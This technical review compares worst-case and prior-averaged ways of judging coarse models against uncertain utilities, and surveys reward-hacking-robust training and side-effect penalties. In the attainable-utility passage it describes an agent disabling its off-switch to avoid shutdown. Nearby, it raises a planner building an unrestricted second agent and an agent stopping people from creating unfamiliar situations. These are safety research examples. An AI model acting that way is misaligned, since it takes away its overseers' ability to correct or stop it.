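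Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise the exact worst case on the same five tasks. They chose the assumed correlation using worst-case results, which doesn't require the true reward. In their own runs, they compared these max-min policies with ones trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The worst-case figures are in standard deviations under the reference policy.

| Task | Assumed correlation | True reward: reference policy | True reward: Laidlaw and colleagues' method | True reward: max-min | Worst case: Laidlaw and colleagues' method | Worst case: max-min |
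|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The max-min policy has the better worst case in all five tasks, but it gets less true reward in three of them. For the chatbot, Liu and colleagues also tried averaging five small reward models, which gave a true reward of 16.12, less than either of the other methods.

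Some of the improvement in the worst case comes from better estimates of the density ratio. Both methods estimate this ratio with a second network, trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. When Liu and colleagues trained that network for longer but kept the older penalty, the worst case improved from −19,600 to −13,500 for traffic and from −27.5 to −8.8 for glucose. For tomatoes it rose to −1.09, better than max-min's −1.37.

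All five policies have a negative worst case, so none is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. The reference policy's own worst case is always exactly zero in these units, because g and χ² are both zero when M equals R. A perfect max-min method would therefore never choose a policy with a negative worst case. The formula is correct, so the negative values mean that training didn't find its maximum.

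The results for other assumed correlations support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each task, from 0.1 to 0.9. The max-min policy earned more true reward than the reference policy for only two of those values in the traffic task, three in the pandemic task, three in the glucose task and five in the tomato task. When they assumed a correlation of 0.1 in the glucose task, the true reward fell to −169.3 thousand, more than twice as bad as the reference policy's, even though assuming a low correlation should at worst keep a policy close to the reference.

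They suggest checking the true reward on a sample of cases, estimating the correlation from that sample, and using the lower end of the confidence interval. This would give the assumed correlation some support but would not fix the training.

Liu and colleagues got better results with a smaller set of rewards. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars, with no negative weights. Within that set, the worst-case values for policies trained this way were 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic, so the policies are guaranteed to be an improvement if the assumption holds. Their true rewards, −675 and −9.90, were also higher than those of the ordinary max-min policies.

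But in both tasks the true reward uses a feature that the proxy lacks. When Liu and colleagues replaced speed with journey time in one task and added political cost in the other, the worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17 respectively, so the certificate depended on having the right list of features.

### Options that the reference distribution leaves out

All these guarantees assume that the new policy takes only options that have positive probability under the reference distribution. Errors on other options don't affect an average under R or a correlation, so the worst case has no lower limit, as with outcomes that a coarse model leaves out. Even the p-infinite set, which otherwise allows only small errors, gives no protection against these errors.

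Laidlaw and colleagues state this condition in their theorem, but a trained policy can still violate it. In the traffic environment, Liu and colleagues estimate that policies trained by the older method spend about 0.04% of their time in situation–action pairs that the reference policy never visits, while their own policies spend none. Liu and colleagues leave these pairs out of their worst-case calculations, so the older method's figure of −19,600 is too optimistic.

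With tomatoes, max-min is a more cautious choice than the older penalty and the better-trained network only if an unfamiliar pair could be more than about 13,500 standard deviations below average. It does worse in the worst case on familiar pairs, but spends about a third as much time in unfamiliar ones.

In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network found no unfamiliar pairs. Liu and colleagues warn that it may have failed to detect them.

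Even when the reference distribution covers everything, someone has to know that the average error is small. Readers of Diffractor's post disagreed about whether this is possible, and one argued that the post obscures most of the difficulty by assuming it. If the limit on average error holds, disastrous plans must be very rare under R, so a quantilizer is already protected against plans such as building a second agent without its restrictions. But a simple way of generating plans may not keep disastrous ones rare, and they could then make up most of the highest-ranked plans.

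Another reader imagined a narrower reference distribution of what people do in one setting through one interface, which a trained model would approximate. The first reader asked how anyone could know that this behaviour was safe without running it many times, including its most dangerous parts.

A calculation supports the first reader's doubt. If a disaster has a 0.3% chance under R, there is about a 5% chance that it won't occur in 1,000 trials. If the stated utility ranks the disaster near the top, an agent sampling from the top 1% can make it 100 times more likely, raising its probability to 30%. So the trials would have to rule out much rarer disasters than those that matter under the reference policy itself.

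The modeller could include only behaviour already known to be safe, but the first reader thought this would restrict the agent too much. That reader suggested drawing broad boundaries around familiar situations and assuming much larger possible errors outside them. If the boundaries apply to what happens in the world and not just to the agent's own plans, an agent that avoids unfamiliar situations has a reason to stop people from creating them.

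## Averaging over a prior on utilities

A modeller who has a prior on utilities can judge a coarse model by its average gap. An unlikely utility then has a small influence, whereas under a worst-case rule its influence is all or nothing. There are several ways to take the average, and one of them can give zero for a bad model.

### Three ways to average the gaps

In the example with three people who each value a different outcome, the gaps are 0.10, −0.04 and −0.06. Suppose the prior gives each person's utility a probability of one third.

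| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | (0.10 − 0.04 − 0.06) / 3 | 0 |
| Absolute gap | (0.10 + 0.04 + 0.06) / 3 | 0.067 |
| Root-mean-square gap | √((0.0100 + 0.0016 + 0.0036) / 3) | 0.071 |

The signed average is the gap for the *mean utility*, which gives each outcome the average of its values under the prior. Here the mean utility is one third for every outcome. A constant has the same expected value under any two models, so the signed average would be zero however bad the coarse model was.

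Positive and negative gaps cannot cancel in the average absolute gap or the root-mean-square gap, so each is zero only if the gap is zero for every utility with positive probability. The root-mean-square gap gives more weight to large gaps and is never smaller than the average absolute gap.

Suppose each person uses the coarse model to choose between the two actions from the earlier example. Their losses are 0.19, 0 and 0.08, which average 0.09. By the argument behind the 2e bound, the average loss is at most the sum of the two actions' average absolute gaps, 0.067 + 0.067 ≈ 0.133. The average signed gap is zero for both actions, so it does not reflect this loss.

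With more than two actions, the modeller should find each utility's largest gap across the actions, then average these gaps over the utilities. Averaging first can hide errors if the model has large gaps at different actions for different people.

### Choosing once by the mean utility

The signed average is the right measure for a single decision-maker who is unsure which utility is correct and has to choose immediately. An action's expected utility is a probability-weighted sum of utilities. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that averaging this sum over the prior gives the same result as averaging the utilities first. Two priors with the same mean utility therefore recommend the same action. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, calls the quantity the decision-maker maximises *expected expected utility*.

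Under the three people's mean utility, both actions are worth one third, so a decision-maker with this prior loses nothing by using the coarse model. In general, the 2e bound also applies to the mean utility, so the loss in expected utility, averaged over the prior, is at most twice the largest absolute value of the signed average gap.

The rest of the prior matters if the decision-maker can learn more before choosing. Suppose the doctor with the unconscious patient thinks b, the value of a partial recovery, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. One treatment guarantees a partial recovery, and another gives a 60% chance of a full one. Without learning more, the doctor picks the second treatment because the mean of b is 0.5, just as if b were certain to be 0.5.

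Suppose a relative knows b. If it is 0.8, the doctor should switch to the partial recovery; otherwise, the doctor should keep to the gamble. The average value is then (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7, so asking the relative raises it by 0.1. If the doctor had been certain that b was 0.5, asking would have added nothing. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines the *expected value of information* as how much an answer is expected to improve the best recommendation. Software can stop asking questions when this value is low.

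A prior also makes wrong answers easier to handle. If the relative is mistaken 10% of the time, asking is still worth 0.07. A wrong answer lowers the probability of the true utility but does not rule it out, so later answers can correct the mistake.

Judging questions one at a time can end an interview too soon. Suppose a treatment leads to one of two side effects with equal probability, and the patient's utility for each is independently 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The alternative has a known utility of 0.7. Learning that one side effect has utility 0.8 raises the treatment's expected utility only from 0.5 to 0.65, so neither question can change the decision by itself. But both utilities are 0.8 with probability 1/4, and the treatment is then better than the alternative by 0.1, so asking both questions raises expected utility by 0.025. Boutilier therefore plans the whole series of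 questions as one decision problem, with a penalty for each question.

All of these calculations need utilities with a common unit, because doubling one candidate utility changes the mean. Boutilier warns that decisions based on expected expected utility are sensitive to how the utilities are represented.

### A formula for the root-mean-square gap

Number the outcomes, and let outcome i have probability p_i in the detailed model, probability q_i in the coarse model and utility u_i. The gap is the sum of (p_i − q_i) × u_i. Its square is the sum, over every pair of outcomes i and j, of

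(p_i − q_i) × (p_j − q_j) × u_i × u_j.

Only the last two factors depend on the utility. Let K_ij be the average of u_i × u_j under the prior. Then

root-mean-square gap = √(the sum over i and j of (p_i − q_i) × K_ij × (p_j − q_j)).

The sum under the root is a *quadratic form* in P − Q. A modeller can compute the matrix K once and reuse it for any pair of models. For the three people, K_ij is one third when i and j are the same outcome and zero otherwise, because nobody values more than one outcome. The formula then gives √(0.0152 / 3), which is the 0.071 in the table.

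The square of the root-mean-square gap also equals the square of the average signed gap plus the gap's variance. Suppose a modeller's best guess at the utilities of A, B and C is 1, 0.5 and 0, and each guess has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The gap is 0.08 under the mean utility, and the root-mean-square gap is about 0.084. Most of the root-mean-square gap comes from the gap under the best guess, and uncertainty about the utility adds little.

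### An average that equals a worst case

A *Gaussian process* is a prior on functions under which the values at any finite list of outcomes have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two outcomes. In *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) review the result that, if the process has mean zero and a bounded kernel, the root-mean-square gap equals the maximum mean discrepancy with the same kernel. That discrepancy is the largest gap over the *unit ball* of the kernel's function space, which is the set of functions whose norm, or size, in that space is at most 1. They credit an earlier version of the result to Klaus Ritter.

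The proof is short when there are finitely many outcomes. Let K be the covariance matrix and √K its matrix square root. Multiplying √K by a vector v gives a utility whose gap is the sum of v_i × w_i, where w = √K(P − Q).

- If v can be any list whose squares add up to at most 1, the utilities are exactly those in the unit ball. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest gap is the length of w.
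- If the entries of v are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the utilities are draws from the Gaussian process. The gap then has mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the length of w.

If the three outcomes have independent values with variance 1, √K leaves every list unchanged, so w is P − Q. The length of w is √(0.0100 + 0.0016 + 0.0036) ≈ 0.123. The utility in the unit ball with the largest gap, also 0.123, gives A, B and C the values 0.81, −0.32 and −0.49.

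This makes the average easy to estimate from two simulators. Kanagawa and colleagues give a formula that needs only the kernel and a sample of outcomes from each model. It adds the average kernel value between pairs of outcomes from the first model to the same average for the second, then subtracts twice the average over pairs with one outcome from each model. The result estimates the squared distance without a search for a worst utility.

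The choice of kernel determines which errors affect the average. Suppose outcomes are amounts of money and the kernel multiplies the two amounts together. Every utility drawn from the prior is a straight line through zero with a random slope, so the distance depends only on the difference between the models' average payouts. A coarse model that replaces a 50% chance of $100 with a certain $50 is at distance zero from the original, although a risk-averse person would care about the difference. With the common Gaussian and Matérn kernels, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

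A prior with a mean of zero is not much use for choosing an action, because the mean utility of every outcome is zero and so every action is equally good. It also makes each utility function as likely as its negative, which does no harm when the modeller is only testing a coarse model.

### The two sides protect different utilities

The unit ball usually doesn't contain the utilities the prior makes likely, even though the average equals the worst case. In the example with three independent outcomes, a utility is in the ball only if its squared values add up to at most 1, but under the prior that sum averages 3. About 20% of draws from the prior fall inside the ball. With ten independent outcomes, about 0.02% do.

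If the kernel's function space is infinite-dimensional, as it is for many common kernels on continuous outcomes, a draw from the prior has probability zero of being in the space, and therefore of being in the ball. Kanagawa and colleagues explain intuitively that a draw is an infinite sum of random terms, and the sum of the first m terms has an average squared norm of m, which grows without limit. They point out that this is not a proof, because the infinite sum does not converge in the space's norm, but a theorem of Driscoll's leads to the same conclusion.

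The draws are too rough to belong to the kernel space. For example, one kernel gives Brownian motion, whose paths are jagged at every scale, while the functions in its kernel space have slopes whose squares have a finite average.

The distance of 0.123 is therefore an upper bound on the gap for any utility in the unit ball, but only the standard deviation of the gap for a utility drawn from the prior. If the prior is right, a modeller who treats 0.123 as a guarantee for the true utility will be wrong about 32% of the time, and the gap will exceed 0.24 about 5% of the time.

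Kanagawa and colleagues also show that, under suitable conditions, draws almost surely belong to a slightly larger kernel space. This bounds the gap for each draw, but the bound depends on the draw's norm, so no single bound holds for all draws.

### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

Researchers have also sampled utilities at random to make artificial agents more cautious. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers designers who give an agent a faulty reward and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken something that the correct reward requires. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of randomly generated rewards. The correct reward need not be among them.

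Let Q_i(s, a) be the most the agent could expect to earn under random reward i if it takes action a in situation s, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus

λ × (the sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|) / (the sum over i of Q_i(s, do nothing)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Like the average absolute gap, the penalty adds up absolute differences over sampled utilities, but it compares acting with doing nothing rather than two models' expected values for one action. Each Q_i assumes that the agent would go on to pursue reward i as well as it could.

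The penalty covers increases in ability as well as decreases. A penalty on decreases alone would allow an agent about to be shut down to disable its off-switch, because doing so can improve its prospects under almost any reward. This problem does not arise with gaps.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, usually with 30 random rewards. Each reward gave every state a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent passed if it achieved the best outcome without the side effect:

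- Crate: pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it.
- Person: bumping into someone who is pacing.
- Switch: disabling the off-switch.
- Vase: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt to collect the reward, then putting it back.
- Pallet: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Method | Crate | Person | Switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, no penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
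| Attainable utility preservation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, penalising only decreases | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Same, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Same, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Relative reachability, an earlier method, penalises making states harder to reach. A version of the new method that looked only one step ahead also failed the switch test, because disabling the switch takes more than one step to have its full effect.

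Five random rewards were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect in the crate test. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the best attainable values of different rewards are correlated, so an action that ruins the correct goal usually affects many others too. But the table supports random sampling less strongly than the other design choices. Changing what the agent compares its action with was enough to cause failures, and Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same choices.

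In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The game has billions of states. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the side effect is damage to green cells, which does not affect its reward. They measured this damage by the 1-Wasserstein distance between the final pattern of green cells and the pattern that would have developed without the agent.

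The experiment used only one random reward, because learning the best attainable value of many would have taken too long in a game of this size. The agent first explored at random, and a network learned to compress each observation into a single number, which served as the random reward. The table compares the trained agent with one that had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
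| Create cells, few green cells nearby | 28% as much | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% as much | Similar |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | 63% as much | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% as much | 111% as much |

The results varied somewhat around these averages. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the penalised agent still caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised one. All the tests also used the environments the agents had trained in.

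An agent with a simpler penalty for changing any cell caused fewer side effects in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward in all four. In the fourth, where cells change by themselves, it usually earned nothing.

The source of the random reward made a large difference. When Turner and colleagues replaced the compression network with a random weighting of the observation, side effects fell by 48% in the fourth task but only slightly in the others. They were surprised that four or eight random rewards worked worse than one, because more rewards had helped in the grid worlds. If the only difficulty were estimating an average over a prior, extra samples should have made the estimate more reliable. Poorly learned values may be part of the explanation, since Turner and colleagues found that more complex random rewards were harder to learn, but they left the question open.

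### Where a prior could come from

An agent can use rewards that nobody thinks are correct, because the penalty only has to preserve the agent's options. A doctor choosing a treatment needs probabilities that reflect what patients want, and other patients are one source of those probabilities.

Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, learn a prior from a database of people's partly recorded utilities. Their example is prenatal testing for Down's syndrome, where the more accurate test carries a higher risk of miscarriage. An outcome combines the test, the result, the condition of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy and the chance of a later one. Even without the very unlikely combinations, 66 outcomes remain. Interviewers can cover about ten outcomes an hour, so a full interview would take more than six hours, and people's answers become less consistent as they tire.

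Chajewska and Koller assume that the population contains several types of people, and that utilities within each type follow a normal distribution. A few answers from a new patient then show which type she probably belongs to, and the model uses this to estimate her other utilities. If half of all patients have values of b near 0.2 and half near 0.8, the mean of 0.5 is far from almost every patient's value. The mean is still the right value to use if a doctor must choose immediately, but one question could show that it is wrong for this patient.

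The prior can also come from a person's own behaviour. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) starts from a normal distribution that a recommendation system has learned for the user, then updates it after each answer. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) chooses the comparison expected to provide the most information about the user's preferences, which is a different aim from improving the decision. For example, a question about an outcome that none of the available treatments can produce may reveal a lot about a patient, but it doesn't help to choose a treatment.

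With no data, people often give every possibility equal probability, but the result depends on how they describe the possibilities. Suppose the doctor knows only that b is between 0.1 and 1. If every value of b is equally likely, its mean is 0.55. A colleague might instead ask how many partial recoveries are worth one full recovery, which is 1/b and lies between 1 and 10. If every number in that range is equally likely, the mean of b is about 0.26. Given a choice between a certain partial recovery and a 40% chance of a full one, the doctor picks the partial recovery and the colleague picks the gamble. Equal weights on a list of utilities have a similar problem, because adding a near-copy of one utility to the list gives that view extra weight.

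The results from the two priors differ much less for the coarse model. The gap for a given b is 0.10 − 0.04b, so the root-mean-square gap is 0.079 for the doctor and 0.090 for the colleague. In this example, a modeller could test the coarse model without settling which prior is better, but the doctor would have to settle that before choosing a treatment.

Assumptions about how similar outcomes are can have a bigger effect on the test. The root-mean-square gap is 0.123 if the values of the three outcomes are independent. It falls to 0.103 if the values of neighbouring outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 and those of A and C, which are two steps apart, have a correlation of 0.25. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.81, it falls to 0.051, because under this prior, moving probability between neighbouring outcomes is unlikely to change expected utility much.

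*Bayesian Quadrature* (Mahsereci and Karvonen, 2026) surveys the same kind of assumption in numerical integration, where a prior on an unknown function gives an estimate of its integral and of the likely error. It explains that convergence is fast and uncertainty estimates are reliable when the prior suits the function. If the values are really independent, a modeller who assumes the correlations of 0.9 would report an error of 0.051, less than half the correct figure of 0.123.

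## Where the worst case and the average agree and where they differ

A modeller who tests the coarse model on the three people's utilities can report the worst gap, 0.10, or the average absolute gap with equal weights, 0.067. Both figures come from the same three gaps, so each limits what the other can be.

### What one figure implies about the other

The average absolute gap never exceeds the worst gap over the same set of utilities, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The Gaussian-process result does not contradict this, because its average and its worst case cover different sets of utilities.

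In the other direction, suppose every utility on the list has a prior probability of at least w. The utility with the worst gap then adds at least w times that gap to the average, so

worst gap ≤ average absolute gap / w.

For the three people, w is one third and the limit is 0.20, twice the actual worst gap. The same argument with squares gives a tighter limit, 0.071 × √3 ≈ 0.123. The modeller can tighten the limit further in this example because the three gaps add up to zero. The positive and negative gaps must then have totals of equal size, so no gap can exceed half the sum of the absolute gaps, which is 0.10, the actual worst gap.

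The limit weakens as the list of utilities grows. With a thousand equally likely utilities, an average gap of 0.001 allows one to have a gap of 1. With a continuous prior, w is zero, so there is no limit.

By Markov's inequality, the prior probability of a gap of t or more is at most the average absolute gap divided by t. If the average is 0.001, the probability of a gap of 0.10 or more is at most 1%. The inequality doesn't identify which utilities make up that 1%. If they belong to 1% of a hospital's patients, the same patients may bear the error every time the hospital uses the model.

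### The prior behind a worst-case choice

Suppose the modeller has a second coarse model, with probabilities (0.56, 0.30, 0.14), and can blend the two by running each some of the time. The second model's gaps are −0.06, 0 and 0.06. The blend with the smallest worst gap runs the first model 37.5% of the time and has gaps of 0, −0.015 and 0.015.

Someone who averages over a suitable prior can arrive at the same blend. Let the prior give the second person a probability of 0.75, the third 0.25 and the first zero. If the first model's share is t, and t is at most one half, the average absolute gap is

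0.75 × 0.04t + 0.25 × (0.06 − 0.12t) = 0.015.

The t cancels, and larger shares raise the average, so no blend beats the worst-case choice under this prior. This prior is *least favourable*, meaning that no other prior makes the modeller's lowest achievable average gap larger.

The general result comes from a game in which the modeller picks a model and an opponent picks the prior over the utilities that makes the average gap as large as possible. If the candidate models form a compact convex set and the list of utilities is finite, the final gap is the same whoever moves first. The best worst-case model is then also optimal on average for some least favourable prior. "Convex" means that a blend of any two candidates is also a candidate, and "compact" means here that the set is bounded and contains its limits.

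*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* proves a version of this for choosing an act when the true distribution could be any in a convex set. With infinitely many possibilities, the priors must also meet certain conditions. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) gives a sufficient set of conditions, one of which is that the priors form a compact convex set. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that without such conditions the theorem can fail and a least favourable prior may not exist.

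Suppose there are two utilities, and three models have gaps of (0, 0.10), (0.10, 0) and (0.06, 0.06). Without blending, the third model has the smallest worst-case gap. But it is not optimal under any prior, because one of the other two always has an average gap of 0.05 or less. If the modeller can blend models, an equal blend of the first two has gaps of (0.05, 0.05), so its worst-case gap is smaller than the third model's.

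The least favourable prior is not necessarily what a worst-case chooser believes, because it depends on which models are available. In the example, it gives the first person no weight, but it would give that person all the weight if the second model were unavailable, even though the people and their values would be the same. We can't infer a belief from the choice of blend either, because a modeller who gives the three people equal weight picks the same one.

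*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) makes this point about choosing treatments from trial data. The uncertainty there is about success rates instead of utilities, but the theorem is the same. The paper uses an example by Stoye in which one treatment succeeded in 550 of 1,000 patients and another in 99 of 100. The minimax-regret rule for this problem picks the treatment whose successes exceed half its patients by the larger number. It therefore picks the first treatment, with an excess of 50, over the second, with 49.

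Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior for this problem assigns probability 1 to a difference of about 0.023 between the two success rates. The difference estimated from the data is 0.44, with a standard error below 0.02. Hardly anyone who saw the data would hold the belief that makes this choice optimal.

The example is contrived, because the rule assumes a fair coin assigns each patient, which would almost never split 1,100 patients so unevenly. But Lim and Park also simulated trials of 1,000 patients with proper random assignment, and in these the rule sometimes rejected a treatment that an ordinary significance test favoured, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 1.

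### Rules in between

A modeller who finds the average too lenient and the worst case too strict can average over only the worst part of the prior. For the worst half, this *tail average* takes the first person's third of the prior and a further sixth from the third person:

(1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.06) / (1/2) ≈ 0.087.

The tail average over the whole prior is the ordinary average, and over the worst third or less it is the worst gap. The tail average reduces the influence of a single extreme utility without excluding it. A utility with a probability of one in a million has a weight of only 0.00001 in the average over the worst 10%.

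Another approach, *distributionally preference robust optimisation*, takes the worst average over a set of priors, as in Hannah's choice between two jackets. If each of the three people has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, the worst prior gives 0.5 to the first person, 0.2 to the second and 0.3 to the third, and the worst average is 0.076. The tail average is a special case, because averaging over the worst half is the same as taking the worst average over all priors that at most double each original probability.

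Hu and colleagues build the set of priors from a small sample of a person's answers. They resample those answers many times to measure how much the estimates vary, then include the priors within a chosen confidence region. As the number of answers grows, the result approaches the one the true prior would give.

| Rule for judging the coarse model | Result |
|---|---|
| Average absolute gap | 0.067 |
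| Root-mean-square gap | 0.071 |
| Worst prior with each probability between 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.076 |
| Average over the worst half of the prior | 0.087 |
| Worst gap | 0.100 |

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) applies the worst-prior idea to a language model that follows instructions such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training on a fixed prior over such weightings can neglect those that are rare but hard to satisfy. Their method keeps shifting the prior, within a limited family of distributions, towards the weightings on which the model currently does worst. They avoid the pure worst case because training would then use only one weighting at a time and jump whenever a different one became the worst.

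Lee and colleagues compared this method with three fixed priors. The prior concentrated on balanced weightings was the best of the three for trading harmlessness against helpfulness and the worst for trading humour against helpfulness. The moving prior matched or beat all three on both trade-offs.

*Power means* give a continuous range of rules for choosing an action. The mean of order p raises each person's expected utility to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. An order of 1 gives the ordinary average. The mean approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches minus infinity. In the detailed model, the two actions from the earlier example compare as follows.

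| Mean | First action (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | Second action (0.31, 0.41, 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Geometric (p near 0) | 0.311 | 0.329 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0.290 | 0.325 |
| Minimum | 0.200 | 0.280 |

The averages tie, but the second action spreads utility more evenly and wins for every p below 1.

The geometric mean also avoids the dispute over units. Multiplying the third person's utility by 10 raises both actions' geometric means by the same factor, about 2.15, and leaves their order unchanged. But the geometric mean needs a meaningful zero for each person and doesn't work with negative values. An action that gives anyone zero scores zero, so whoever sets the zero points can give one person a veto.

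### The case for averaging

The case for averaging begins with the premise that stakes matter. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 51% confident that harming people is no worse than failing to prevent the same harm. This person could seriously harm many people to spare others a slightly greater harm. Going ahead seems reckless, because it would be gravely wrong if the 51% view is mistaken, while refusing would be only slightly wrong if that view is right. The premise counts against simply following the most probable view, but a defender of the worst case can accept it, because a worst-case rule would refuse too.

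The second premise, that probabilities also matter, does separate the two rules. MacAskill and colleagues consider Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. If he is right, keeping the money is gravely wrong, and if he is mistaken, giving it away may be slightly wrong because people have reasons to look after themselves. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that the first wrong is at least ten times as serious as the second, but perhaps less than a hundred times. If each wrong is weighted by its probability, someone who gives Singer's view a 10% chance should donate, and someone who gives it less than 1% may keep the money. Minimax regret requires the donation however small the chance, as long as Singer's view is in the set.

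But this reasoning requires probabilities precise enough to distinguish 10% from 1%, and few people could defend that much precision about a moral view. It also requires one of the views to be right, so it does not apply to a hospital whose patients want different things.

The last premise is that people should treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the usual theory of decisions under uncertainty already covers some necessary truths. For example, someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 if it is a 7. They also describe Sophie, who thinks it is wrong to eat a person but isn't sure whether a chicken counts as one. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be odd if she had to find out before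 deciding what to eat.

This is a good argument for using one rule for both kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't settle which rule. MacAskill and colleagues accept that if people should give extra weight to bad outcomes when they are unsure of the facts, they should do the same when they are unsure of values. They also say that imprecise probabilities would need the same treatment in both cases. A defender of worst-case rules for factual uncertainty can therefore accept the analogy.

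### The case for the worst case

Arguments for using the worst case most often rest on the premise that nobody has a defensible prior. For example, the doctor and the colleague had equally natural priors on b and chose different treatments. MacAskill and colleagues mention that a max-min rule might be right for someone who has no idea what probabilities to assign.

But people rarely know that little. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed partial recovery and a 20% chance of a full one. The mean of b is 0.55 for the doctor and 0.26 for the colleague, both above 0.2, so both prefer the partial recovery. A rule that uses the worse of their two priors also chooses it. A max-min rule over every b from 0.1 to 1 takes the gamble, because b might be 0.1. When the available priors agree, a rule that ignores them discards information for no clear benefit.

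Irreversible loss is another reason for caution. Suppose draining a wetland has a value of 1 under a view with probability 0.9 and −5 under a view with probability 0.1, while leaving it alone has a value of 0. The max-min choice is to leave it alone, because the worst case of draining is −5. Draining it now has an average value of 0.4, so averaging seems to favour draining even though the loss is irreversible.

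But an average can also include the value of what people might learn. If a year of inquiry would show which view was right, waiting would be worth 0.9 on average, because the owner would drain the wetland only if the first view was right. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces that value by more than 0.5. The two rules disagree only when further inquiry would not help or would not help enough to outweigh the harm from delay, and in those cases the −5 should already reflect that the loss is permanent.

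The third premise is a duty to each person. When the utilities belong to different patients, one patient's gain does not compensate another for a loss, so a hospital may owe each patient an acceptable result. This is the strongest of the three premises, but it applies only when the utilities in the set represent people.

Even for groups, the duty does not clearly support using the minimum. Suppose one treatment is worth 0.90 to 99 patients and 0.30 to the hundredth, while another is worth 0.31 to everyone. Max-min selects the second, so 99 patients each lose 0.59 so that one can gain 0.01. The geometric mean gives extra weight to the worst-off patient but still favors the first treatment, which scores 0.89 against 0.31 for the second.

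### When the choice depends on what did not happen

Worst-case choice has another drawback when decisions come in stages. Suppose a council is waiting for a court ruling that is equally likely to go either way. If the council loses, the law settles the outcome, which is worth 10 to one group of residents and 0 to another. If it wins, it can build a park, worth 4 to the first group and 3 to the second, or a library, worth 0 to the first and 5 to the second.

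| Plan if the council wins | First group's expected utility | Second group's expected utility | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Library | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Before the ruling, the max-min rule favours the library. If the council wins and then compares only the outcomes that are still possible, it switches to the park, whose worst remaining outcome is 3, compared with 0 for the library.

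The council can keep to its plan by adding to each group's utility what that group would have received after a defeat. The park then scores 14 and 3, the library scores 10 and 5, and the library still wins. But if a defeat had been worth 0 to the first group and 10 to the second, the same calculation would favour the park. The council's choice therefore depends on what each group would have received under a ruling that was never made. The first group can fairly object that it never received the 10 that now counts against it.

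Averaging avoids this problem. With equal weights, the other branch adds the same amount to both buildings' scores, so the park wins before and after the ruling, 3.5 to 2.5.

Decision theorists have studied the same conflict for people with a set of probabilities instead of a set of utilities. In this literature, *consequentialism* means ignoring branches that did not happen, and *dynamic consistency* means keeping to the original plan. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) reports that, in general, no updating rule preserves both for people who are averse to uncertain probabilities. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) cites Epstein and Le Breton's broader result that, under certain minimal assumptions, any approach other than maximising expected utility leads to dynamic inconsistency.

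Sets with a particular structure are an exception. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) cites a proof by Epstein and Schneider that max-min choice is dynamically consistent exactly when the set of priors is *rectangular*. Roughly, this means the worst case after one event can combine freely with the worst case after another. Liu, Chen and Xu's multistage plans stay the same under a similar condition on utilities.

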